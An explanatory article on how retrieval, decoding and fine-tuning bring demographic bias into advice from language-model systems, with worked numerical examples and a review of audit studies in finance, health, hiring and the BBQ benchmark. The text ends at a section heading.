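# How Retrieval, Decoding and Fine-Tuning Bring Bias into Advice from Language Models

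## What is an LLM advisory system, and what counts as bias in its advice?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that continues text. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next piece of text. Software picks one, appends it, and runs the program again until the answer is complete. An LLM advisory system combines this model with instructions, a search over documents, settings for picking the text, and extra training. People ask it for advice on questions such as how much to save, whether to see a doctor, and what salary to ask for. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which around half of adults in the United States and the United Kingdom reported using language models for financial guidance.

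Bias in such advice can come from patterns the model learned from its training text. The search may also supply different documents to different clients, the rule for picking text may turn a slight difference in probability into a large difference in the answer, and the extra training may pass on the habits of whoever produced the examples. Testing the original model on its own is therefore a poor way to measure bias in the finished system.

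### One request, step by step

In a hypothetical example, two 45-year-old clients each earn $70,000 a year and have $100,000 saved. They ask a retirement adviser what share of their savings to put in stocks. Their messages are identical except that one begins "I am a man" and the other "I am a woman".

Software first joins each message to the organisation's standing instructions (such as "recommend diversified funds") and splits the combined text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The word "woman" is one token among perhaps several hundred. All later steps are computations on this sequence of tokens.

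Many advisers then search a document collection for passages related to the question and give them to the model along with it. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The retriever, which selects the documents, either matches words or uses an embedder, a model that turns texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meaning get similar lists. Sometimes a reranker reorders the results before they go to the model. With an embedder, the word "woman" in the woman's question makes its list of numbers slightly different from that of the man's question, so the closest passage may be different too. His search might return a general guide to stock allocation and hers a leaflet for women on protecting their savings, even though nobody wrote a rule to treat the two clients differently.

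The model now computes its probabilities. These depend on every part of the prompt, as Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, point out, including details and turns of phrase that the user never meant as information. Suppose the answer has got as far as "You should put about", and only three continuations are possible:

| Continuation | Probability for the man | Probability for the woman |
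|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 60 percent | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| 70 percent | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Decoding is the procedure that turns these probabilities into an actual answer. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the man hears 70 percent and the woman 60. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities; over many repeats the man's advice would average 62.2 percent and the woman's 61.5. The same model, with the same probabilities, produces a difference of ten points or of less than one. (A setting called temperature moves a system between these extremes, by making likely tokens more dominant when it is low and less dominant when it is high.)

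The probabilities come from training done long before either client wrote. The first round of training, on a very large body of text, adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts text well. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as an organisation's own past advice. Developers also use human ratings. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and further training pushes the language model towards answers with high predicted ratings. Any of these data can reflect past differences in how people were treated. *Gender differences in financial advice*, which draws on minutes from about 27,000 real advisory meetings, reports that human advisers recommended more costly products to female clients. A bank that fine-tuned a model on minutes like those would present that pattern to it as correct advice.

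A language model's advice is rarely a single percentage. In an example from Choukhmane and colleagues, a simulated client aged 26 earns $68,810 and has $24,380 saved. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 advised the client to keep three to six months of essential expenses in a savings account, invest perhaps 15 to 25 percent of gross pay automatically and spend the rest without guilt. A second, smaller model converted this advice into $44,378 of spending, $5,400 for bonds and $12,445 for a diversified stock fund, so about 70 percent of the new saving went into stocks. Comparing advice between people requires this kind of conversion, which can add its own errors.

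### Advice gap and directional skew

Write *a(x, g)* for the advice, expressed as a number, that a system gives to a client with circumstances *x* who belongs to group *g*. A matched-pair test asks the same question twice with only one personal attribute changed and compares the answers. The advice gap is the average difference over *n* matched clients:

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[a(x_i, 1) - a(x_i, 0)\right]$$

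Let group 1 be women and group 0 men. If the system recommends that three female clients hold 58, 70 and 45 percent in stocks, and that their male counterparts hold 60, 70 and 49 percent, the differences are −2, 0 and −4, and the advice gap is −2 percentage points. The same formula works for yes-or-no advice if yes is coded as 1 and no as 0. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) used prompts that require a number or a yes or no: whether two days of unexplained weight loss call for a doctor, what salary a software engineer in Seattle should ask for, and whether unpaid overtime in New Hampshire is illegal.

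Because *G* is an average, differences in opposite directions can cancel out. If a system recommends ten points more stock to half the women than to their male counterparts, and ten points less to the other half, *G* is zero even though every woman gets different advice from her counterpart. It therefore makes sense to look at the spread of the differences as well.

The gap also leaves out whatever men and women do differently when they write. Choukhmane and colleagues separated the two effects by taking prompts that real people had written, keeping those that did not reveal the writer's gender, and inserting "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. They then fitted

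$$Y = \beta_D \cdot \text{FemaleAuthor} + \beta_S \cdot \text{FemaleLabel} + \delta + \varepsilon$$

where *Y* is the recommended choice, δ adjusts for age, income and employment, and ε is the unexplained remainder. The coefficient β_S is an advice gap in the sense used here. It accounted for about a third of the gender difference in recommended diversified stock holdings, and what people wrote (β_D) for the rest. Foltyn and Olsson (2026), in *The Worth of a “Wo”*, ran the barest form of the matched-pair test: they changed the single word "man" to "woman" in prompts to 33 models. A label is not the only way to signal a group, though. Names, dialect and earlier conversations do it too, and Tonneau and colleagues found that different signals of the same group can give gaps of different size and even of opposite direction. A reported gap should always come with the signal that produced it.

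Directional skew is a different quantity. It is a systematic lean towards one side, such as a political view, a gender or a product, on questions designed to favor neither. Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, score each answer on whether it relates to side 1 and whether it relates to side 2, subtract, and average:

$$b = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\left[b_1(s) - b_2(s)\right]$$

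Here *S* is the set of answers, and *b₁* and *b₂* are each 1 or 0. The skew ranges from −1 to 1. If conservative is side 1 and a system gives the conservative answer to 70 of 200 policy questions and the liberal answer to the other 130, the skew is (70 − 130)/200 = −0.30. The same formula works for the documents in a collection, the passages a search returns, and the answers a model gives without any documents, so an auditor can compare them all on one scale.

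A score of zero does not distinguish a balanced answer from an irrelevant one, because an answer that mentions both sides and an answer that mentions neither both score zero. Treating zero as unbiased is also a choice. For example, one of Kim and colleagues' questions asks for someone credited with memorable novels or plays, and either a man or a woman is a correct answer. A system that named men and women equally often would not reflect the historical record of famous playwrights, and someone might reasonably prefer one that did.

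An adviser that steers every client to its owner's fund, when a rival fund is equally good, has a strong directional skew but no advice gap. If it instead recommends the two funds equally often overall, but sends women to its owner's fund and men to the rival, it has an advice gap and no directional skew.

### Stereotypes, errors and chance

Stereotyping associates a group with a trait. It can appear in the wording of advice even when the recommendation stays the same. Kantharuban and colleagues found that chatbots described recommended neighborhoods as "chef-friendly" to Hispanic users and "foodie-friendly" to Asian users. The UK government's guidance *AI Insights* (2026) distinguishes representational harm, which comes from portrayals that misrepresent a group, from allocational harm, which affects who gets jobs, care or money. A gap in the stock shares recommended to different groups is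 relevant to allocational harm, even if the text contains nothing offensive.

Unequal accuracy means that the system is wrong more often for one group. Unlike an advice gap, it can be measured only when the right answer is known. Suppose the right advice for everyone is to hold 60 percent in stocks. The system tells every man 60 percent, but it tells half the women 40 percent and the other half 80 percent. The advice gap is zero because both groups are told 60 percent on average, yet the system is right for all the men and none of the women.

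Language models also often give different answers to an identical request, so a difference within a single matched pair may reflect this inconsistency rather than a response to gender. Choukhmane and colleagues sent the same prompts through their whole procedure five times, and the recommended stock share had a median standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points. When they repeated only the translation of a fixed piece of advice into numbers, it fell to 1.6 points, so most of the variation came from the advice. If every answer varied independently by 6.5 points, the difference between two single answers would have a standard deviation of 6.5 × √2, or about 9.2 points, even without bias. Averaging over 400 matched pairs would reduce the chance error in the gap to about 0.5 points. An audit therefore needs replicates (repeats of an identical request) as well as matched pairs.

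### When a difference is justified

None of these measures is enough to establish that a difference is wrong, because good advisers adapt to their clients. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) cites earlier work in which tailoring answers to users' gender or race made the answers more helpful. It also lists types of questions, including health advice, where these attributes should have made no difference but did.

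*Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, sets a strict rule. When two users differ only in their apparent demographic group, and the task is unrelated to it, any systematic difference in the answers is bias. For example, a more technical explanation for a user who looks male cannot reflect his expertise, because the model has no evidence of it. The rule allows personalisation based on other evidence about the user.

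Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, object to making identical treatment the general standard. The military draft in the United States applies only to men, so a legal adviser that gave men and women the same answer would be wrong. The researchers reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 rewarded ignoring group differences. They also distinguish descriptive questions, which facts can answer, from normative ones, which need a stated value.

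Whether advice counts as biased also depends on what the user wants. Kantharuban and colleagues compare a student who says that she is Black when asking about universities with one who only mentions volunteering for an organisation that serves Black communities. The first student may welcome suggestions of historically Black colleges, but the second has not asked for her race to be considered. Removing every sign of identity does not solve this, because the default recommendations in the researchers' tests suited White users best. The researchers argue that a chatbot should tell users when identity has shaped its advice.

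It is hard to say whether an adviser should tell a woman to spend less each year in retirement than a man with the same savings, because women do live longer on average and their savings have to last longer. *Record U.S. Life Expectancy Raises Bar for Retirement Readiness*, in 401(k) Specialist, gives official figures for life expectancy at birth in 2024 of 81.4 years for American women and 76.5 for men. Suppose, for illustration, that a table gives a 65-year-old woman another 21 years and a man of the same age another 18. If each spreads $400,000 evenly over those years, ignoring returns, she can spend about $19,000 a year and he can spend about $22,200.

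The argument for using gender is that nobody knows when a particular person will die, and ignoring a reliable average may leave her short of money at 88. The Actuaries Longevity Illustrator, a planning tool from the American Academy of Actuaries and Society of Actuaries, uses gender along with age, smoking and health, with a warning that actual lifetimes can differ significantly from the estimate. Chief Justice Burger took this side in *Los Angeles Dept. of Water & Power v. Manhart* (1978), a U.S. Supreme Court case about an employer that had required women to pay 14.84 percent more than men into its pension fund. He wrote in dissent that nothing should prevent the use of reliable statistics where a plan cannot be tailored to the individual.

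The majority of the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed. Many of the women would not outlive the average man, and they would have received smaller paychecks with no compensating benefit. The Court held that "even a true generalization about the class is an insufficient reason" to disqualify someone whom it does not fit, and it noted that actuaries could find differences by race as well. In its *Test-Achats* judgment (2011), the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down an exception that had let member states permit insurance premiums and benefits to differ by sex, with effect from 21 December 2012.

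Both rulings concern what people must pay or what they receive, whereas a client can reject advice. An adviser can also ask about smoking, health and family history before relying on sex. This weakens the objection to using the table, provided the adviser discloses its use and shows the result under the other assumption. But the table does not justify every difference. If the system told the woman to spend $5,000 a year less than the man, the table in the example would account for about $3,200, and the other $1,800 would need another explanation. A longer retirement is also not an obvious reason to hold fewer stocks, so life expectancy does little to justify the gap in the opening example.

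The advice gap is defined for clients who are alike in every *relevant* respect, and the argument over life expectancy is about whether it counts as relevant. An auditor has to decide what counts as relevant before looking at the results.

### What a stage can do to a difference

Each stage of the system can enlarge or reduce a difference in advice that earlier stages produced, or introduce a new one. A search introduces a difference when the model alone would have advised both clients alike, but the word "woman" in the question makes the search return a more cautious leaflet. In the opening example, greedy decoding enlarged a difference from 0.7 points to 10. A retrieved passage can also reduce a difference, for instance by giving one allocation rule based on age and income that leads the model to the same number for both clients.

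Stages can also be biased in opposite directions. Kim and colleagues imagine asking "Who is a famous singer?" of a system whose embedder favours men and whose document collection favours women. The search might return a text about Michael Jackson or one about Whitney Houston, and knowing that each part is biased is not enough to predict which. Replacing one of the two parts with a neutral one could make the whole system more biased.

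Greedy decoding can hide a difference in the model's probabilities without reducing it. Suppose the probabilities of recommending 50, 60 and 70 percent in the opening example were instead 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60 for the man and 0.15, 0.35 and 0.50 for the woman. The averages would be 65 and 63.5 percent, a gap of 1.5 points, but greedy decoding would give both clients 70 percent. Someone who recorded only the final advice would find no gap until the operator switched from greedy decoding to sampling.

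## What do tests of the final advice show, and what do they leave unexplained?

An output audit tests a system by examining only the advice it gives in response to questions. Anyone with access to a chatbot can run one, and most published research on bias in language-model advice uses this method. Nearly all of these studies test a model on its own, without the document search or fine-tuning that a bank or clinic might add, so their results may not apply to advice systems in actual use.

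### Financial advice

Etgar, Oestreicher-Singer and Yahav, in *Implicit bias in LLMs*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4 for investment advice 2,400 times. The client was always 30 years old with $150,000 to invest. At each of three incomes, the researchers compared a job that ChatGPT had listed as female-dominated with one it had listed as male-dominated, such as a registered nurse and a web developer who both earned $76,000. The answers differed a good deal:

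| Recommendation | Share of answers, female-dominated jobs | Share of answers, male-dominated jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Start or invest in a business | 29.3% | 60.8% |
| Speculative investments, such as cryptocurrency | 20.9% | 48.8% |
| See a financial planner | 57.9% | 37.2% |
| Pay off debt | 24.6% | 14.7% |
| Insurance and health accounts | 19.1% | 2.3% |

The researchers also asked 243 people who had studied finance or accounting to rate the riskiness of each kind of recommendation from 1 to 7. The kinds given more often for the male-dominated jobs averaged 5.28, compared with 2.75 for those given more often for the female-dominated jobs.

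Occupation is an awkward signal of gender because it can itself be relevant to the advice. Etgar and colleagues therefore collected another 1,600 answers for nurses and web developers who stated their gender. GPT-4 suggested a business 13.6 percentage points more often to men than to women, and 16.6 points more often to web developers than to nurses. Together, these differences come close to the 33.8-point difference between the original nurse and web developer. For insurance and health accounts, the gender difference was only 1.9 points (not statistically significant), while the occupation difference was 15.4. A bank that saw only the first set of answers could easily have attributed all of the differences between the nurse and the web developer to gender.

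Mahajan (2026) reports a larger gap in *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset*. She collected 31,734 answers from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for invented Indian clients who differed in gender, age, education, employment, caste and place. In the part of the data that left out caste and district, men who followed the advice would have an average of 386,900 rupees, 46.8 percent more than the women's average of 263,600.

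But the profiles did not say what the clients owned or earned. GPT-4o supplied the starting figures as well as the final ones, and its average starting figure was 99,300 rupees higher for men than for women. The projected gain from the advice was 122,200 rupees for men and 98,200 for women, so only 24,000 of the final 123,300-rupee gap arose after the starting point. Most of the final gap therefore reflects GPT-4o's assumptions about the wealth of Indian men and women, which an adviser with access to clients' bank balances would not need to make. A few very large estimates also pull the averages up. The median final figure was 120,000 rupees for men and 100,000 for women, a gap of 20 percent.

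When the profiles named one of 777 districts, the average gap fell to 7.9 percent. Mahajan concludes that GPT-4o relies more on gender when the profile gives no location. That may be right, but the two sets of profiles also differ in age. The 23,310 district profiles are 777 districts × 5 levels of education × 3 kinds of employment × 2 genders, which leaves room for only one age. The first set covered thirteen ages from 18 to 70, and its gender gap grew with age and was especially large at 70. Leaving out older clients could therefore explain some of the fall.

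Final resources also differed by caste. They were 72,600 rupees lower for clients from Other Backward Classes than for those in the General category, 114,000 lower for Scheduled Castes and 113,100 lower for Scheduled Tribes (official Indian categories for disadvantaged groups). The starting assumptions again account for most of these differences, since the projected gains were only 15,600 to 26,500 rupees lower.

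Mahajan also compared the wording of paired answers to men and women and found an average similarity of 0.44, where 1 means the same vocabulary in the same proportions. But two answers to an identical prompt also differ in wording, and the dataset has only one answer to each prompt, so it can't be used to measure how much.

### Favourite products and simple rules

Skew towards a product can affect every client, whatever their group. Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation*, asked seven models to recommend stocks, mutual funds, cryptocurrencies and savings accounts. They varied the budget, the investment term and the client's appetite for risk, and left out personal details such as age. Across its stock recommendations, Alibaba's Qwen-Plus allocated 31.57 percent of the money to Apple. GPT-4o named Microsoft in about 83 percent of its stock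 answers.

To summarise this concentration, the researchers used the Gini index:

$$GI = \frac{2\,(1x_1 + 2x_2 + \dots + nx_n)}{n\,(x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_n)} - \frac{n+1}{n}$$

Here *xᵢ* is the number of recommendations (or the amount of money) that product *i* receives, with products ranked from least to most, and *n* is the number of products that appear at all. If a model names three stocks once each and a fourth 97 times, the index is 0.72. The index for money averaged 0.93 across the models and types of investment.

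A model that recommended only Apple would score zero on the index, even though its advice would be as concentrated as possible, because *n* would be 1 and there would be no second product to compare. A high score doesn't establish that the advice is bad, either. An index fund that follows the market also holds far more Apple than shares of a small company, though much less than 31.57 percent. *Biased echoes*, by Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann, makes a more informative comparison, with a fund that covers the world's stock markets. Portfolios from older versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini carried more risk than that fund on all five of the paper's measures, which included concentration in American companies, concentration in single sectors and high fees.

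Both groups of researchers suspect that the bias comes from the training text, which covers famous companies heavily. Neither group varied the training data, so this remains a guess. Zhi and colleagues tried four changes to the prompt, including an instruction to be fair, but these lowered the Gini index by only 0.02 on average.

Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, looked at which facts about a client determine the advice. They gave four OpenAI models 1,000 invented clients, with details such as age, income, savings, debt and investment timeline, and a list of 20 products to choose from. They then fitted a simpler statistical model that predicted each allocation from the client's details, and calculated the share *sⱼ* of its predictive weight that fell on each detail *j*. Their measure of concentration is

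$$FC = \sum_j s_j^2$$

A measure of how concentrated the weight is across a client's details would be 0.10 if ten details counted equally, and 1 if only one counted. For GPT-4o's stock allocations it was 0.78, because the client's stated risk tolerance carried 88 percent of the weight. For the newer GPT-5.4, risk tolerance carried 55 percent. Ross and Lo call this reduction to a few facts "heuristic collapse". They argue that it falls short of the legal standard for investment advice, which also requires attention to how much risk a client can afford.

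The profiles did not mention gender, so the study did not measure whether the advice differed between men and women. But a rule that ignores gender can still give them different advice on average. Suppose an adviser recommends 40 percent in stocks to anyone who says "conservative" and 80 percent to anyone who says "aggressive". If 60 percent of women and 40 percent of men call themselves conservative, and the rest say "aggressive", the average recommendation will be 56 percent for women and 64 percent for men.

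Whether this is bias depends on why the men and women answer differently. If the women want less risk, the advice matches what they asked for. If men and women with the same appetite for risk describe it differently, the women are given eight percentage points less stock because of how they describe it. Ross and Lo cite evidence that people answer such questions inconsistently and call themselves bolder when markets are rising. A matched-pair test would find no gap in either case, because it changes the client's gender and keeps the stated risk tolerance the same.

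Ignoring a fact can also do harm. If one group more often has no savings, an adviser that overlooks savings will give that group unsuitable advice more often, even though it treats any two matched clients alike.

Ross and Lo also repeated the test, this time requiring the models to search the web. The weight on risk tolerance in GPT-4o's cash allocations fell from 82 to 42 percent. The three GPT-5.4 models gave different clients more similar portfolios than before. An audit without the search would have missed both changes.

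### Career and health advice

Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, tested whether the tone of career advice depends on who is asking. They put 30 questions to GPT-4 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1-70B, using eight versions of each question that varied the user's age, gender and status as US-born or immigrant. Neither model refused to answer anyone. GPT-4 used more hedging words, such as "might" and "perhaps", with younger US-born men than with older US-born women. The difference was 0.33 hedging words per 100 words, or about half a word in a typical 150-word answer. This was half a standard deviation of the paired differences (*p* = 0.012).

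The study compared 28 pairs of identities on four measures in two models, making 224 comparisons in total. About 11 of these would fall below *p* = 0.05 by chance even if identity had no effect. The researchers did not correct for this, and they describe their findings as exploratory.

Auditors can compare salary advice easily because it is a number. For *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*, Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2024) sent 98,800 prompts to each of four versions of ChatGPT, asking what opening offer to make for a new hire at Google. Changing the pronouns made a statistically significant difference to the answer in all four versions. Switching to another version, or asking as the employer instead of the employee, made a larger difference.

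Audits of medical advice have reached different conclusions. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with different social descriptions of the patient. The models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for others, and recommended advanced imaging more often for patients with high incomes. These differences remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, a study of emergency triage, also reports significant differences by race and sex in many models. For example, Claude 3 Sonnet gave Black men an average score of 2.71 and Asian men 3.10, where a lower score means higher priority.

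For pain treatment, however, Young and Matthews (2026) found very little bias in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* They tested 24 configurations of 17 models on 56 cases, and either stated the patient's race and sex or suggested them with a name. Each comparison used the same case and the same random seed (the number that starts a program's random choices), which removes some of the chance variation. None of the 1,386 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple testing. Any differences in pain ratings were smaller than one point on a scale from 0 to 10.

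The evidence on opioids is weaker. An earlier part of the study, with four models and six cases, could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points. The dose depended far more on the choice of system than on the patient. One configuration gave the same White male patient the higher opioid dose in 6 percent of its responses, while another did so in 93 percent.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Some of the largest differences in Omar and colleagues' study were by sexual orientation and income, which Young and Matthews did not vary. Deciding whether a patient needs imaging is also a different task from choosing a painkiller. Still, a finding of bias in "medical advice" does not extend to every medical question.

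Large differences in advice sometimes have a good reason. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026) asked six models how to quit smoking, on behalf of twelve users of different ages and levels of expertise. GPT-5.5 named prescription drugs in 22 percent of its answers to 16-year-olds and 88 percent of its answers to 40-year-olds, and every model showed a gap of at least 32 percentage points. US regulators have not approved these drugs for adolescents, so age is relevant here.

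In five of the six models, users who claimed expertise received fewer facts than novices did, which is harder to defend. Claude Sonnet gave novices an average of 4.17 of seven basic facts and experts 2.74, perhaps because experts presumably know them already. But the users also differed in smoking history and occupation, so expertise may not fully explain the gap.

Telling the six models to give everyone the same core facts narrowed the gap between teenagers and adults in all of them, by 25 to 62 points, but it did so by requiring the models to name the drugs to teenagers as well. An auditor who looked only at the size of the gap would have counted that as an improvement.

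### Single ratings and side-by-side rankings

Audits of hiring and similar decisions have produced conflicting results even about which group the models favour. Lukk (2026), in *FairFund-Bench*, cites a study in which two models preferred candidates with female names when choosing from a group, but gave women lower salaries when assessing candidates one at a time. Lukk suspected that the format of the question was responsible. He wrote requests for charitable aid, varied the names on them, and had 14 models rate each request alone, rank several together, or divide $10,000 among them.

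In the single ratings, the models favoured ethnic minorities. Black claimants received 0.09 points more than White claimants on a five-point scale. In the rankings, Asian claimants placed 0.067 positions lower than White claimants, while Black claimants were not ranked lower. The models also showed smaller racial differences when the purpose of the test was obvious. The differences in dollar awards came to $36 when the requests in a group were identical except for the names, and $121 when the requests also differed in content.

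Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent five models 40,726 requests, using applications that differed only in the name. They did not find the reversal, and none of the 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction, whether the models rated applicants, ranked them or said yes or no. In the hiring ratings, Black applicants scored 0.047 points higher than White applicants (95 percent interval 0.002 to 0.092), about half of Lukk's figure.

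A result of "no difference" means little if the test could not have detected one, so Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings. Their analysis estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but it could not reliably distinguish 0.10 from zero. With extra data, they could rule out a ranking penalty in hiring as large as the one Lukk found. They could not do so in lending or triage, where the smallest detectable differences were 0.132 and 0.232 positions. They also allowed the models to declare ties, and some of the earlier disagreement may come from audits that forced a strict order.

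The layout of the test also affected the rankings, with applicants at the top of the list gaining 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect was 0.049 standard deviations, but the data do not settle which effect is larger. Rewording the instructions lowered Black applicants' ratings by 0.01 points when the researchers compared the same applications. The drop had first appeared to be 0.32 points because the Black names in that part of the test had gone to weaker applications.

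*Monocultural Biases* (2026), another study of hiring, found similar results from single ratings and from comparisons of two applicants. The evidence for a reversal comes mainly from charitable aid, so we shouldn't assume that every audit would show one. The study also compared models before and after the later stages of training, and found that this training shifted ratings against applicants over 40 by 0.075 points on a ten-point scale. An audit of only the finished models could have found a bias against older applicants, but could not have shown where it came from.

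### One gap, three possible causes

In the opening example, a 45-year-old man hears that he should put 70 percent of his savings in stocks, and a woman in the same position hears 60. At least three different systems could give this advice, all with greedy decoding:

- **Documents.** The search returns a general guide for the man and a cautious leaflet for the woman. With the guide, the model gives 70 percent a probability of 0.9 and 60 percent a probability of 0.1. With the leaflet, these are reversed.
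- **Decoding.** Both clients get the same guide, and the model's probabilities are those of the opening example, in which 70 percent is narrowly the likeliest answer for the man and 60 percent for the woman.
- **Training.** Both clients get the same guide, but the organisation has fine-tuned the model on old advice that was more cautious for women. The model now gives 70 percent a probability of 0.9 for the man and 0.1 for the woman, with the rest on 60 percent.

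The table gives the advice gap, in percentage points, after each possible repair, assuming that fine-tuning had no effect on the gap in the first two systems.

| Cause of the gap | No repair | Same documents for both | Sampling instead of greedy decoding | Model without fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | −10 | 0 | −8 | −10 |
| Decoding | −10 | −10 | −0.7 | −10 |
| Training | −10 | −10 | −8 | 0 |

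An output audit covers only the "no repair" column. More replicates would not help, because greedy decoding would return 70 and 60 every time in all three systems. If an operator blamed the documents and rewrote the whole collection, the advice would stay the same in two of the three systems. Finding the cause requires changing one part of the system and checking whether the advice changes.

A defender of output audits can reply that the client receives the advice, not the probabilities or the search results. The woman hears 60 percent whichever part is responsible, and if that is unfair to her, it is equally unfair in all three systems. An output audit also measures the parts' combined effect. If a biased embedder and a document collection biased the other way cancel out, tests of each part would flag both, even though the system treats its clients alike. And a journalist or regulator can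 run an output audit without the company's cooperation.

This is a good argument for judging a system by its output. But testing the output does not help anyone choose a repair, and the result applies only to the configuration tested. The range from 6 to 93 percent in Young and Matthews' opioid results suggests how much a new model or different settings could change the result. Even an operator who knows that the leaflet caused the gap, and replaces it, has to ask the system both clients' questions again to see whether the gap has closed.

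## When do the documents a system reads make its answers more biased?

The cautious leaflet described earlier changes the advice the woman gets only because it is part of the prompt. The model stays the same, so without the leaflet the old probabilities return.

A passage has the most influence when the question leaves the answer open. Suppose someone asks which of two new students, a boy and a girl, is bad at math, and the search returns a passage that repeats the stereotype about girls. Suppose also that the passage multiplies the model's weight on "the girl" by four. The model then rescales the probabilities of the three possible answers to add up to 100 percent.

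| What the model reads | The girl | The boy | Not enough information |
|---|---|---|---|
| No facts about either student | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| No facts, plus the passage | 50% | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| The boy failed every test | 1% | 97% | 2% |
| The boy failed every test, plus the passage | 4% | 94% | 2% |

With greedy decoding, the passage changes the answer to "the girl" only when there are no facts. People who ask for advice often leave out facts that the answer depends on, such as their debts or how soon they will need the money, so many of their questions resemble this case.

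### The BBQ benchmark

Much of the research on this problem uses the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, introduced in *BBQ* (2021). It has 58,492 questions about nine social dimensions, including age, gender, race and religion. Each question has three possible answers: one that fits a stereotype, one that goes against it, and some version of "unknown".

*Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala, 2025) gives an example in which a man and a woman are late for a board meeting, and the question is who the secretary was. The ambiguous version gives no further information, so the right answer is "unknown". The disambiguated version adds that the woman was running the meeting and the man was taking the notes, so the right answer is the man. The benchmark needs both versions because a model that always answered "unknown" would get every ambiguous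 question right and every disambiguated one wrong.

Zhang and colleagues measure bias with a score called Diff-Bias. For ambiguous questions it is

$$D_{\text{amb}} = \frac{n_{\text{stereotyped}} - n_{\text{counter}}}{n}$$

where the numerator compares how often the model picks each kind of definite answer and *n* counts all the ambiguous questions. This is a directional skew, with the stereotype as side 1. If a model gives 20 stereotyped answers, 8 counter-stereotyped ones and 72 "unknowns", it scores 0.12, or 12 on the percentage scale that the researchers use. For disambiguated questions, the score is the model's accuracy when the facts fit the stereotype minus its accuracy when they contradict it.

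The ambiguous score can never exceed the percentage of questions that get a definite answer. A model that answers "unknown" 98 percent of the time cannot score above 2, whatever stereotypes it has learned. Anything that makes the model answer "unknown" less often therefore allows those stereotypes to raise the score further.

### Collections of stereotypes

Zhang and colleagues built a collection of 64,142 single-sentence documents from nine existing datasets of stereotypes. The sentences came in opposed pairs, such as one that says women can't drive and one that says men can't, so the researchers could ask the same questions with only the stereotyped sentences, only the counter-stereotyped ones, or the full mixture. They tested 16 models, which usually received the ten sentences closest to the question.

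The table below shows how Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct answered ambiguous gender questions. The last two columns are calculated from the score and the share of "unknown" answers, assuming that every other answer named one of the two people.

| Collection | Diff-Bias | "Unknown" | Stereotyped answers | Counter-stereotyped answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.45 | 98.3% | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| Stereotyped | 12.21 | 86.2% | 13.0% | 0.8% |
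| Mixed | 5.80 | 89.4% | 8.2% | 2.4% |
| Counter-stereotyped | 0.79 | 84.1% | 8.3% | 7.5% |

Without documents the model hardly ever guessed. With stereotyped sentences it guessed in about 14 percent of cases, and nearly all of those guesses followed the stereotype. It guessed most often with the collection in the last row, where it also gave many more stereotyped answers than it had without documents. The score doesn't reflect this increase because guesses against the stereotype nearly cancel it out.

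All 16 models had higher bias scores with the stereotyped collection than without documents, and for ten of them the 95 percent confidence intervals did not overlap. The mixed collection raised the score in eight models and lowered it in eight. With the stereotyped collection, model size made little difference, as the score rose by 12.7 points in the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and by 14.0 in the 7-billion-parameter one. The score of OpenAI's o4-mini, which is trained to reason before answering, rose from 2.12 to 9.67.

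These increases appeared even though the prompt called the retrieved sentences "social impressions" and warned that they might contain stereotypes. An organisation would more likely instruct its advice system to rely on the documents it retrieves.

When the question supplied the facts, the documents usually mattered much less. With the stereotyped collection, the 72-billion-parameter model's disambiguated score moved only from 1.19 to −0.50. Mistral-7B-Instruct was an exception, with its score rising from 0.50 to 14.09.

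The researchers also compared three ways of searching the mixed collection: an index built on OpenAI's embedder, an embedder called Contriever, and BM25, which matches words. BM25 returned the smallest share of stereotyped sentences (46 percent, against 49 for the OpenAI index and 59 for Contriever) but gave GPT-3.5 its highest bias score, 17.41, against 11.31 and 9.77. The share of stereotyped documents in the search results is therefore a poor predictor of bias in the answers. The researchers tested each retriever with five models, and the interval for ambiguous questions lay entirely above the no-document interval in only one of the 15 combinations. Their conclusion that all three retrievers consistently amplify bias is therefore too strong.

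Across three models, the bias score rose sharply with the first three retrieved sentences and then levelled off or fell after five, perhaps because later results were less relevant.

### How much biased material it takes

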